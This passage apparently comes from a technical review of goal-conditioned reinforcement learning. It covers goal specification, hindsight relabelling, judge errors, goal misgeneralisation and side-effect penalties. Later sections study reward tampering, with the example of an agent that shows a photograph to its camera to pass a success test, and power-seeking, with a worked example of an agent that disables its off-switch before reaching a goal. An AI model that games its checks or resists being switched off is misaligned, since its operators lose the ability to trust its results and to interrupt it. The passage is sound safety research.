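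The same reward can also teach an agent to end episodes early by dying. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examined a PPO agent after 10 billion steps in Craftax-Classic. The agent completed almost every achievement and collected a diamond in 35% of 10,000 test episodes, but 69% of the episodes ended with it walking into lava. Once few achievements remain, the agent has little reward left to gain, and it loses 0.1 for each point of health lost to starvation. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. In nearly all these cases, the agent was short of food, water or energy. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped and the agent got better at collecting diamonds and eating plants.

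In the full game, the external reward has not been enough either. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used that reward to train PPO agents with a transformer network. The agents scored an average of 36.6 out of a possible 226 after about a billion steps and 41.9 after two billion. A training schedule built on detailed knowledge of the game's rules raised the two-billion-step score to 46.7, but no agent completed any of the nine hardest achievements. After a billion steps, the agents without that schedule reached the second dungeon floor in about 0.5% of episodes, which is hardly better than Dual LEO's record at that stage of the game.

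## Which tasks can be stated as goals

The wrapper hides the external reward, and with it the designer's judgement of which outcomes matter and by how much. A user who later gives the agent a goal restores part of that judgement. This is enough for some tasks, but for others no single situation describes what the user wants.

### What a goal leaves out

In Cliff Walking, an agent whose goal is to reach the exit, cell 47, learns only to take as few steps as possible, but its shortest route also earns the best external reward. This would no longer be true if a fall put the agent in cell 35, directly above the exit, instead of back at the start. The shortest route would then be to step right from the start, onto the cliff, and reach the exit on the next move.

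| Route to cell 47 | Moves | Total external reward | Value under the 1-and-0 signal, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | −13 | 0.54 |
| Off the cliff | 2 | −101 | 0.95 |

An agent trained only to reach goals should now step onto the cliff every time, because a commanded goal can't include the penalty for falling. An agent trained on the external reward should still walk around it. The reward for stepping onto the cliff is 99 lower than for any other step, so avoiding a fall is worth a detour of up to 99 steps.

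A user could get closer to the original reward by adding a marker to the observation that records whether the agent has fallen in the episode, and commanding "cell 47, no fall". A fall would make that goal unreachable for the rest of the episode, so the agent would have a reason to avoid the cliff. But this makes a fall unacceptable no matter what avoiding it requires, which is stricter than the original reward. Someone also has to know before training that falls matter.

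In Pathological Mountain Car, the reward is 500 for reaching the steep hill and 10 for reaching the easy one. The converted agent learns no preference between the hills. Åström and colleagues supplied one by commanding the steep hill as the agent's goal.

The user who chooses the goal also has to consider how likely the agent is to reach it. Suppose the steep hill gives a reward of 500 and the easy hill gives 10, and the agent always reaches the easy hill. If it reaches the steep hill in 5% of attempts, aiming for that hill earns 25 on average, ignoring discounting, so it is the better choice. At 1%, the average falls to 5 and the easy hill is better. Training on the external reward is meant to teach the agent which hill to aim for, but with a converted agent the user has to decide.

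The user may also care about something the agent cannot observe. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) defines goals as preferences over what the designer observes, which need not match what the agent observes. If a robot's camera cannot show scratches on the floor, no goal image can specify an unscratched floor. A person who sees the floor could still give the robot a lower reward for scratching it.

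### Goals that specify too much

A goal can also specify more than the task requires. The task in Pathological Mountain Car is to get the car past position −1.6 at any speed. But the wrapper's goals are full observations, so the goal for the steep hill was a position of −1.6 and a velocity of 0.

This can make the wrapper miss real successes and count false ones. The invented scaling rule from earlier divides position errors by 2 and velocity errors by 0.14, and counts a distance below 0.1 as success. Under this rule, a car that crosses the summit at a speed of 0.02 is 0.14 away from the goal, so it gets no signal for completing the task. A car that comes to rest at −1.45 is 0.075 away, so the wrapper would count a success and end the episode before the car reached the summit. Åström and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

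Telling the wrapper to ignore velocity would solve this in Mountain Car, but would require knowledge of the particular environment. Åström and colleagues are instead extending their goals to ranges of values. A goal selection rule could then also make a goal easier by widening its range.

Florensa and colleagues had already defined a goal as a set of states:

S(g) = { s : d(f(s), g) ≤ ε }

Here f selects the features that matter for the goal, d is a distance and ε is the tolerance. If position were the only feature, reaching the summit at any speed would satisfy the goal. But the designer chooses f before training, so an agent trained on position goals cannot later be given a velocity goal.

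### Letting the user mark which variables count

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, leave this choice until after training. Their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, adds a query to each goal. The query q is a list with a 1 for every variable that has to match and a 0 for every variable to ignore. A state s′ satisfies the goal g if

(1 / |q|) · Σ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

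where |q| is the number of ones in the query. The left side is the average squared error over the marked variables.

Suppose a car crosses the summit with a scaled position error of 0.02 and a scaled velocity error of 0.2, and ε is 0.01. If the query marks both variables, the average squared error is (0.0004 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.0202, and the car misses the goal. If it marks only position, the average squared error is 0.0004, and the car succeeds.

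The method relies on the fact that an agent that reaches a state also reaches every goal set containing it. At each training step, the learner picks a reference state, often from later in the same recording, and draws a random query that marks every variable, a random selection of them, or a block of neighbouring ones. It then applies the success test above and otherwise trains as usual. One robot task has 28 variables, so a single state can serve as an example for 2²⁸ − 1 (about 268 million) queries.

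The network receives the query, the current state and the reference state. In the part of the input that compares the two states, learned placeholder values replace the variables that are not part of the goal. The network also receives the full current state separately, because controlling an arm requires its joint angles even when they are not part of the goal. After training, the user provides a reference state and a query, and can change either without retraining.

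Vélez García and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from OGBench, the benchmark that includes the teleporter maze. They applied it to five learning methods, including imitation, contrastive learning and a form of Q-learning. The robot-arm tasks involve moving cubes and operating objects such as drawers. The benchmark checks only the objects, but the full state also includes the arm's joints and speeds.

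| What a relabelled goal has to match | Robot-arm tasks | Point mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Every variable | 24.5% | 47.2% |
| The variables in a query | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| The task's own variables, fixed before training | 60.6% | 47.6% |

The method therefore gives the learner most of the benefit of knowing in advance which variables matter to the task. In the point mazes, every state variable matters, so this knowledge would add almost nothing.

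Results on individual tasks differ widely from these averages. On one task with two cubes, queries raised a learner's success rate from 0% to 49%, while fixing the task's variables in advance raised it only to 9%. But when a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, queries lowered the success rate from 82% to 54% with one learner and from 61% to 30% with another. Ignoring irrelevant variables should have helped there, so learning to answer many queries seems to have a drawback of its own.

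In another test, the researchers gave one trained network several queries about an arm and a cube. They compared it with a network trained to match every variable.

| What has to match | Trained on full states | Trained with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 93% | 100% |
| Cube position, in the air | 65% | 99% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
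| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The combination of cube position and rotation remains difficult. Vélez García and colleagues list gaps in the data and interference between variables as possible reasons. Gaps in the data cannot be the whole explanation, since the other network learned from the same recordings and did better. The order of the variables may also matter, because training favoured blocks of neighbouring variables and this is the only combination in the table whose variables are not neighbours in the state's list.

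The queries can require variables to have particular values, within a tolerance, but they cannot express "at least this far", "either hill" or "anywhere except here". They also need a list of meaningful variables, which a camera image does not provide. The results come only from fixed recordings.

### Tasks that are not about arriving

A goal set still describes only where an attempt should arrive. Many tasks also depend on what happens before or after that moment.

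| Kind of task | Example in Cliff Walking | What a test for arrival misses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid something | Reach cell 47 without falling | Whether the agent fell on the way |
| Maintain something | Stay in cell 24 for 50 steps | What happens after the agent arrives |
| Act in a certain way | Always move in the same direction | Which moves the agent made |
| Trade one thing for another | Fall only if it saves more than 99 steps | What each outcome is worth |

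Adding memory to the observation can turn some of these tasks into goals, as with the marker for falls. A counter of consecutive steps in cell 24 would do the same for staying there. Each addition creates more situations for the agent to learn about, and someone has to decide what to record.

A goal also doesn't specify which failures are worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid that contains a flag to reach and a fire. If the task is only to reach the flag quickly, an agent that walks into the fire and one that stands still forever both receive 0 under the 1-and-0 signal.

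### Goals as a special kind of reward

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition: the state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. A goal is the special case in which entering the goal set earns 1, everything else earns 0, and nothing counts after arrival. If P(t) is the probability of first arriving on move t, the value of a policy is

P(1) + γP(2) + γ²P(3) + …

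Lei and colleagues describe a policy's value as the discounted probability of reaching the goal. A policy that arrives in three moves half the time and otherwise never arrives has a value of 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405 at γ = 0.9. Without discounting, its value is 0.5, the probability of arriving.

Any task that a user can state as a goal can therefore also be expressed as a Markov reward. The reverse is false, because a single goal cannot reproduce the difference between rewards of 500 and 10. A task that no Markov reward can express therefore cannot be stated as a goal either, unless the definition of the state changes.

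Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In an example equivalent to one of theirs, an agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and pressing either button moves it to the other room. Its task is to use a different colour in each room, so it may press red in the first and blue in the second, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both of these policies optimal, then red and blue are both optimal choices in each room. Pressing red in both rooms is then also optimal, although the task forbids it, so no Markov reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

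Another of the paper's examples is "always move in the same direction." The agent's position does not show which way it has been moving, so the reward cannot depend on that direction. If the state included the previous move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move would be enough.

Abel and colleagues found tasks with no suitable Markov reward in nearly every setting they tried. They generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and defined each task as a set of acceptable policies. The share of tasks without a suitable reward grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a reward for a task or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward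 that works in both.

### Ways of stating more

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, checking for each pair whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

Linear temporal logic can express several of the missing tasks. Its formulas combine conditions with words such as "eventually", "always" and "until", and a policy's score is the probability that it satisfies the formula. An ordinary goal is written as "eventually in cell 47". Avoiding the cliff on the way is written as "not on the cliff until in cell 47", and a maintenance task uses "always".

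Temporal logic can also express an absolute ban, which Markov rewards cannot. Suppose an agent runs forever with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. It is certain to fall eventually, so it scores 0 for "never fall", while an agent that cannot fall scores 1. A discounted reward cannot separate the two so sharply, because the expected loss from falling shrinks smoothly to 0 as the risk does. With a penalty of 100 per fall and γ = 0.95, the risky agent's expected loss is 0.001 × 100 / (1 − 0.95) = 2. The gap between the "never fall" scores is smaller in short episodes, since the risky agent gets through 300 steps without falling 74% of the time.

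A temporal logic formula is either true or false for an entire attempt, so it is poor at expressing trade-offs. If an agent has three routes that always take 13, 15 and 17 steps, a formula can divide them into acceptable and unacceptable ones but cannot rank all three. A Markov reward of −1 per step ranks them from shortest to longest.

Other objectives require other methods. Average reward over an unlimited future can rank policies in ways that discounted rewards cannot, but it ignores anything that happens only at the beginning. A user who wants at least a 50% chance of success, and doesn't care about more, has to apply a threshold to the policy's expected return. A user who wants the safest policy, with speed used only to break ties, may have a ranking that no single number per policy can reproduce. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 methods is both the most expressive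 and easy to train on with current techniques.

A planner can also combine goals into longer tasks. *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) uses skills trained to reach goals to carry out tasks written in a related logic. Without discounting, the planner can use each skill's value as a measure of how likely the skill is to reach its goal. The planner handles the extra requirements, so the goal-reaching agent does not have to learn them. But a planner that only chooses the next destination has little control over what the agent does on the way there.

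### Goals in words

An instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf without spilling" can combine a destination with a restriction, and the user does not need to know the state's variables to write it. However, it is difficult to check whether an attempt satisfied the instruction. Relabelling the attempt is also harder, because the final state does not come with a sentence describing what the agent achieved. Recent methods use a language model, or a model that also takes images, for both checking and relabelling.

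Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to robot arms. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers trained such models with GRPO, which has the robot attempt an instruction several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

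Training makes actions more likely if they come from attempts with a positive advantage. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

The new method, Learning from Hindsight, works on groups in which most of the attempts failed or, at its default setting, any group that averages below 0.8:

1. It picks one failed attempt at random and shows the video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene.
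2. The vision-language model writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot did not touch anything.
3. The same model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.
4. The robot's model trains on the new instruction and scores as well as on the original ones.

Suppose the instruction was "put the green container in the bowl" and all eight attempts failed, but two of them put a roll of tape in the bowl. If the instruction is changed to "put the tape in the bowl", the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successes each get an advantage of 1.73 and the six failures each get −0.58. Because the method scores the whole group, it also keeps the attempts that failed at the substitute goal. HER's "future" strategy leaves those attempts out.

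The robot chose its actions while following a different instruction. To correct for this, the update weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new instruction to its probability under the old one. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all the earlier steps, but the typical product was about two in a trillion. Xu and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio, typically 0.94, and accept a small bias.

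On simulated tasks with familiar scenes but changed instructions, the method matched GRPO's final performance after 6 rounds of training instead of about 30, using about a fifth as many attempts. On a physical arm, it reached 56% success within 160 attempts on one new task that the robot initially could not do at all, compared with 22% for GRPO. For the original instruction, both methods relied on the simulator or a person to judge success.

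This worked only when the new labels were right. On a task to close a microwave, the starting model never succeeded, and training with relabelled attempts eventually raised its success rate to 94%. When the new instructions were shuffled between groups and everything else was kept the same, success stayed at 0%. Random rewards, or a reworded version of the original instruction, brought little improvement over GRPO. Learning to open the microwave door or put a mug inside seems to have helped the robot learn to close the door.

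*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels the failed attempts of language-model agents that use websites and software tools. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven and end up with one slightly over the limit. Its work would be a good answer to a request with a higher limit. The system discards attempts with serious reasoning errors, extracts what the others achieved, and has one language model write a request that fits. A second model from a different developer must then confirm that the attempt satisfies the request.

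Ding trained models from 2024 on these examples together with successful attempts. On new tasks, these models did 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points better than models trained only on the successes. For instance, a small model's success rate on website tasks rose from 17.8% to 26.5%. Repeating the process twice with the improved model's own failures added less than 2 points.

### When the judge is wrong

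When a judge mistakes a failure for a success, it trains the agent to repeat the failure. This usually does more damage than missing a success, which wastes an attempt. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), simulated judges with deliberate errors rewarded agents for following instructions in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Agents whose judges accepted failures did worse than agents that got no reward for following instructions.

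When success is rare, most of a judge's positive labels can be wrong even if the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. It accepts 45 successes and about 48 failures, so more than half of its positive labels are wrong. Writing a new instruction to fit each attempt reduces this problem, because the attempt is then much more likely to be a real success.

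A judge can also be made more cautious. *VLAW* (2026), on training robots, reports that a vision-language model counted too many failed attempts as successes when it answered only yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false successes in a sample of 40 attempts. Xu and colleagues found that removing either the "Nothing" or the "unsure" option made learning less efficient.

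Three people checked a sample of the new requests in AgentHER. They found 10 errors in 169 requests (94.1% valid) when one model had judged them, and 4 in 137 (97.1% valid) when two had. The difference could be due to chance. Ding also measured how weaker checks affected the small model on website tasks.

| Training data | Invalid requests | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges and all checks | 2.9% | 26.5% |
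| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No screening of failed attempts | 7.5% | 23.8% |
| No minimum confidence | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random requests | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Successful attempts only | None added | 17.8% |

Versions with more errors had lower success, although they also differ in which attempts they keep. Even training on attempts relabelled with random requests worked better than using no relabelled data, so about 2.6 of the 8.7 points gained do not seem to depend on correct labels. The microwave robot was much more sensitive to errors. It started with no successes, so shuffled instructions left it with almost nothing correct to learn from, whereas Ding's models also trained on 500 successful attempts.

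Some systems let the model rewrite the attempt as well as the goal, which introduces another kind of error. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write directions for goals that an agent could have reached. For example, after failing to pick up a grey key in a text-based grid world, the agent got directions to a grey star it had seen on the way. In a test of 40 sets of directions, the agent reached the goal with 34. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the directions, and in the other four the agent did not follow them.

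The system keeps the shortest directions it has for each goal, so a short but impossible route could block a longer one that works. Hu and colleagues say this was very rare. Their method earned 80% more reward than a basic agent in the grid world. On a second benchmark, where agents gathered information from simulated colleagues, it used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the basic agent but was less accurate than a method that only wrote general notes about past attempts.

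Consistent errors are harder to correct than scattered ones. If a judge always mistakes the tape for the green container, the robot learns the same wrong meaning from every relabelled example, and more data only reinforces it. Adding a second judge helps only if it does not make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by still having a person or the simulator score the original instruction. A robot that put the tape in the bowl would get no reward for "put the green container in the bowl", whatever the vision-language model called the tape.

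## What goal-conditioning does and does not control

A user steers a goal-conditioned agent by giving it a goal. Åström and colleagues' agents have four properties that each give the user less control than they seem to. People can read and change the goal, there is no hand-written reward for the agent to exploit, training does not teach the agent to prefer one goal over another, and a user can redirect the agent without retraining it.

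### When the agent pursues something else

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents on arcade-style games, typically with 100,000 randomly generated levels and 200 million steps, and then changed one feature of the levels.

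| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze, first version | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze, second version | A yellow line in a random place | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
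| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

CoinRun correctly rewarded only the coin, which was worth 10. But in every training level, running to the end earned as much as going for the coin. When the coin was moved, the agent could still get past the enemies and obstacles, but its goal did not carry over. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The problem was harder to fix in the first maze, where the agent kept relying on position until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

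None of these agents was goal-conditioned. Each learned from one fixed reward and had no goal input, so a user could not command a different goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the framework as one for goal-conditioned agents, which does not match the experiments. Applying the result to a converted environment therefore requires a further argument. Suppose an engineer converts CoinRun but leaves the coin at the right-hand end during training. Every goal image in which the character touches the coin also shows the end wall, so an agent that looks only for the wall passes the success test. If a user later gives the agent a goal image of the character touching a coin in the middle of a level, the agent may still run to the wall.

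Robot policies that take written commands provide more direct evidence that a policy can ignore its goal input. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such policies on simulated tasks. Modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%, but changing the instruction made little difference. Further tests showed that the policies tended to ignore instructions completely. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every command with a generic one such as "do something". One policy still succeeded 96.2% of the time on the benchmark's Object tasks, but only 5.4% on its Goal tasks.

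*LangForce* (2026) attributes this to a "vision shortcut". When a policy can infer the task from the scene, it can do well in training without reading the command. Several of the Goal tasks share the same scene, so the policy needs the command to know which one to do. The conditional entropy H(command | scene) measures how much uncertainty about the command remains once the policy has seen the scene. With one task per scene, it is 0 bits. At the start of a Cliff Walking episode under the uniform goal selection rule, all 48 goals are equally likely, so it is log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits, and the agent cannot do well without reading the goal. Random practice goals therefore address this failure well, but they do not vary anything that the environment holds fixed, such as the position of the coin.

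Training to maximise average return can also leave the problem in place. Suppose the coin is at the end in 98% of levels and elsewhere in 2%, and collecting it is worth 1. An agent that always runs to the end earns about 0.98 on average, close to the maximum. Its regret, the gap between the best possible return and its own, is 0 in most levels but 1 in the others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that nearly maximises the average return, but not training that nearly minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they did not always find the policy required by the theory. Goal-conditioned training usually maximises an average over commanded goals, so an agent that fails at one goal in 48 loses only about 2%.

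Predicting which goal an agent will learn is still an open problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict it from how the agent was trained, using more than 100 training pipelines and testing each on over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Commands that the agent cannot carry out

A user can also command a goal the agent cannot reach. Cell 40 in Cliff Walking is part of the cliff, so under the 1-and-0 signal every action has a true value of 0 for that goal. A DQN agent still picks the action with the highest estimated value, which here depends only on the network's errors. The agent still moves around, and the user may mistake this for an attempt to reach the goal.

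The value estimates offer a partial remedy. With γ = 0.95, the farthest reachable cell has a value of 0.51 from the start, so an operator could refuse any command whose estimated value is below, for example, 0.25. This would work well for goals the agent has practised, but the estimate may be as unreliable as the agent's behaviour for goals outside its training range. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) trains a separate evaluator to judge whether a target is feasible, for agents that generate their own targets while planning. Rejecting infeasible targets greatly reduced the harm those targets caused in several kinds of planning agent.

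The value estimates an operator reads may also fail to predict what the agent does. PPO trains a policy and a separate value network, and in CoinRun these learned different things. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the value estimate was highest just before the wall. DQN avoids this mismatch because it acts directly on its value estimates, but methods with a separate policy network, such as SAC and the contrastive learners, do not.

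### Passing the success test without doing the task

The conversion removes some familiar ways of exploiting a reward. Murphy's hypothetical soccer agent could collect a bonus every time it touched the ball, but an agent that gets 1 for success and then starts a new episode cannot collect the same success twice. Training still maximises a signal, though, which now comes from the success test, and in the wrapper that test checks only the observation.

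Suppose the goal is a camera image of a tidy room. Tidying the room takes 60 moves, and holding a photograph of the tidy room in front of the lens takes 5. With γ = 0.95, the value of tidying is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05, and the value of using the photograph is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. An agent that has discovered both should use the photograph. Hindsight relabelling would help it learn to do this, because an attempt that accidentally ended with the photograph in front of the lens would go into the buffer as a success at reaching the goal image.

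So far this is an argument about incentives. In the three environments that Åström and colleagues converted, no action can alter a sensor, so their experiments could not have revealed the problem. The closest demonstration is the simulated robot that learned to open the wrong drawer because a scoring model rated the result highly. In that case the cameras worked properly and the error was in the scoring model.

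*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralisation, and suggests that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of misgeneralisation. The photograph could be an example of either. If the agent finds it during training and it passes the test, the test is wrong, and more training reinforces the behaviour. If the agent uses photographs only after training, then "tidy the room" and "make the image match" were indistinguishable in every training episode, and the agent may have learned either goal. More varied training helps in the second case only if something other than the camera determines success.

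There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with goals defined by observations. Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that an agent can be optimal at such goals without knowing the underlying world. In the extreme case, every state produces the same observation, so every goal image already matches and the agent has nothing to learn. Defining goals by the true state avoids this, although the agent may then be unable to tell when it has reached a goal.

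An engineer can make tampering harder by basing the test on something the agent cannot influence, such as a second camera behind glass or the simulator's internal record. But this requires knowing which parts of the environment the agent can affect, and the wrapper was meant to work without that knowledge.

### Harmful goals and damage on the way

Åström and colleagues write that their agent does not value any goal above the others. This mostly helps with control because training does not give the agent a preferred outcome that could compete with the user's command. But it also means the agent practises harmful outcomes along with useful ones. In Frozen Lake, the holes are valid goals and the agent learns to fall into them on command, so someone has to restrict which goals a user may give.

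A harmless goal can also lead to harmful behaviour on the way. A humanoid that vaults a wall has done nothing wrong by the success test, since its goal specifies only a position. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose a remedy that doesn't require a list of forbidden effects. Their reasoning is that damage matters because it can make later tasks impossible. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for keeping future goals within reach:

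extra reward in s = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i), the probability that goal i will be the next task, is equal for all possible states. Vᵢ(s) is the value of reaching goal i from s, which is γᴺ if the goal is N moves away and 0 if it can't be reached. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much weight the future gets relative to the present.

Suppose there are four possible future goals, each three moves away from where the task ends, and two of them need an intact vase. At γ = 0.9, each reachable goal has a value of 0.729, so the average is 0.729 if the vase survives and 0.365 if it breaks. The shortcut through the vase takes four moves, the detour takes six, and finishing the task is worth 1. Leaving out the small extra rewards on the way, the totals for β = 2 are:

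- shortcut: 0.9⁴ × (1 + 2 × 0.365) = 1.13
- detour: 0.9⁶ × (1 + 2 × 0.729) = 1.31

Without the extra reward, the shortcut would win by 0.66 to 0.53.

This version has a flaw. If a person is about to eat some sushi, the agent can keep future goals involving the sushi within reach by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's state with s′, the state that would have resulted from a default course of action, such as doing nothing for the same number of steps. In a deterministic environment, the value of each future goal becomes

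min( Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′) )

If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, Vᵢ(s′) is 0, so the agent gets no extra reward for saving it. The agent still loses reward for breaking a vase that would have survived by default. In deterministic environments, this extra reward provably never gives the agent a reason to depart from the default. The proof does not cover stochastic environments.

The method was tested in small grid worlds. The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode. The first row counts taking the sushi, and the other rows count damage such as pushing a box into a corner. Both future-task columns use the comparison with doing nothing.

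| Environment | No extra reward | Reward for being able to return to the start | Future tasks, exact values | Future tasks, learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start stops working once the task requires something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The agent has then already lost that reward, so it gets no further penalty for doing more damage. When the exact future-task method left out the comparison with doing nothing, its agent took the sushi in every episode.

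The learned version estimates values with a network that takes the goal as an input, so a converted agent already has much of what the method needs. But errors in the learned values keep the method from preventing a good deal of damage, even in worlds this small. The method also gives equal weight to every future state, including ones nobody should want. Someone also has to define the default, and doing nothing is a poor default for an agent driving a car.

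### Goal-reaching with safety constraints

More recent work penalises particular failures or blocks them outright. *Arrive and Survive* describes Safe-CRL, a correction for contrastive learners in tasks where a fall or a collision ends the attempt. A small extra network estimates Z, the chance that a randomly drawn future step comes before any failure, and the policy maximises the usual score plus log Z. In the earlier example, where an action leads to failure after three more states, Z is 0.27, so the score falls by 1.31. If an action leads to no failure, Z is 1 and the score does not change.

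Safe-CRL was tested against the uncorrected learner on 12 simulated tasks. With 64 layers, it raised the time a four-legged robot spent at its goal from 277 to 684 steps out of 1,000, and the time for a humanoid that had to avoid pits from 8 to 474. Survival time improved on all 12 tasks, but the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal at all fell on five. The method needs only one bit of information, whether the episode ended in failure, so it does not account for damage that lets the episode continue, such as a broken vase or a fall in Cliff Walking.

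Other approaches need someone to identify the danger. In the danger-zone test by Zhang and colleagues, their own method mostly avoided the zone's centre. Agents trained with HER either approached the goal but still entered the zone, or stayed out of it only because they remained far from the goal. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the protection outside the policy, in a filter that checks each proposed action and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The filter does not depend on the goal, so it would suit an agent whose goal keeps changing, but the standard way of calculating an exact filter does not scale beyond six continuous variables.

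In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), a learner reached its goal with substantial probability and no safety violations in a grid world and a driving task, while two competing methods had many violations. The goal was fixed in both tasks, so the result does not show that a commanded agent would stay safe across all its goals. Hindsight relabelling can also make risky actions look safer than they are, as with the simulated car that ran red lights.

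### Redirecting the agent, and what most goals have in common

A goal-conditioned agent can switch tasks without retraining if it can reach the new goal, but that is uncertain when success on individual goals varies as widely as it did in Frozen Lake. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that this flexibility also carries a risk. An agent that people can direct toward many outcomes will behave similarly for most of them, because most require it to survive and keep its options open.

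One example is Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Suppose the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks the best. Death is best in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is best in the other four, so twice as many orders lead the agent to survive as to die.

The theorem generalises this count. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and call whatever directs the agent, such as a reward function, its setting. Suppose that n different rearrangements turn any setting that favours A into one that favours B, and that no two of the resulting settings are the same. Then, among all the rearrangements of a setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. The proof is a counting argument that does not assume the agent is optimal, only that changing the setting redirects it in this way. DQN fails this condition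 in Montezuma's Revenge because it never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward for items elsewhere.

In the study, redirecting an agent means retraining it with a different reward. A goal-conditioned agent trains once and then receives different commands, but the theorem covers any procedure with a parameter θ, and the commanded goal can serve as that parameter. In Cliff Walking, for example, entering cell 47 ends the episode, and the agent can reach 37 other cells. If A is cell 47 and B is the other 37, replacing the command "47" with any of the others redirects a competent agent from A to B. The theorem then gives a ratio of 37 to 1, meaning that the agent avoids cell 47 under 37 of its 38 achievable commands.

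This is correct but harmless, because the agent still goes to cell 47 whenever someone asks. The theorem counts commands without weighting them by how often people give them, so it does not measure how likely the behaviour is in use. Getting from this count to a danger requires an environment that offers the agent a way to resist its operators, and an agent capable enough to find it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be easier to redirect and therefore more prone to seek power, but they label much of this step speculation.

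In an invented example of how the danger could arise, a goal is ten moves away, and there is a 30% chance that an operator switches the agent off before it arrives. With γ = 0.95, setting out directly has a value of 0.7 × 0.95⁹ = 0.44, while spending two moves on disabling the switch first has a value of 0.95¹¹ = 0.57. An agent trained on this signal would learn to disable the switch for any goal at that distance. Being able to change the command does little to help an operator who can no longer interrupt the current one. The method of Krakovna and colleagues uses a comparison with doing nothing, which removes one incentive of this kind because the agent earns no extra reward for gaining more options than the default would leave. The agent still has an incentive to finish the current task.

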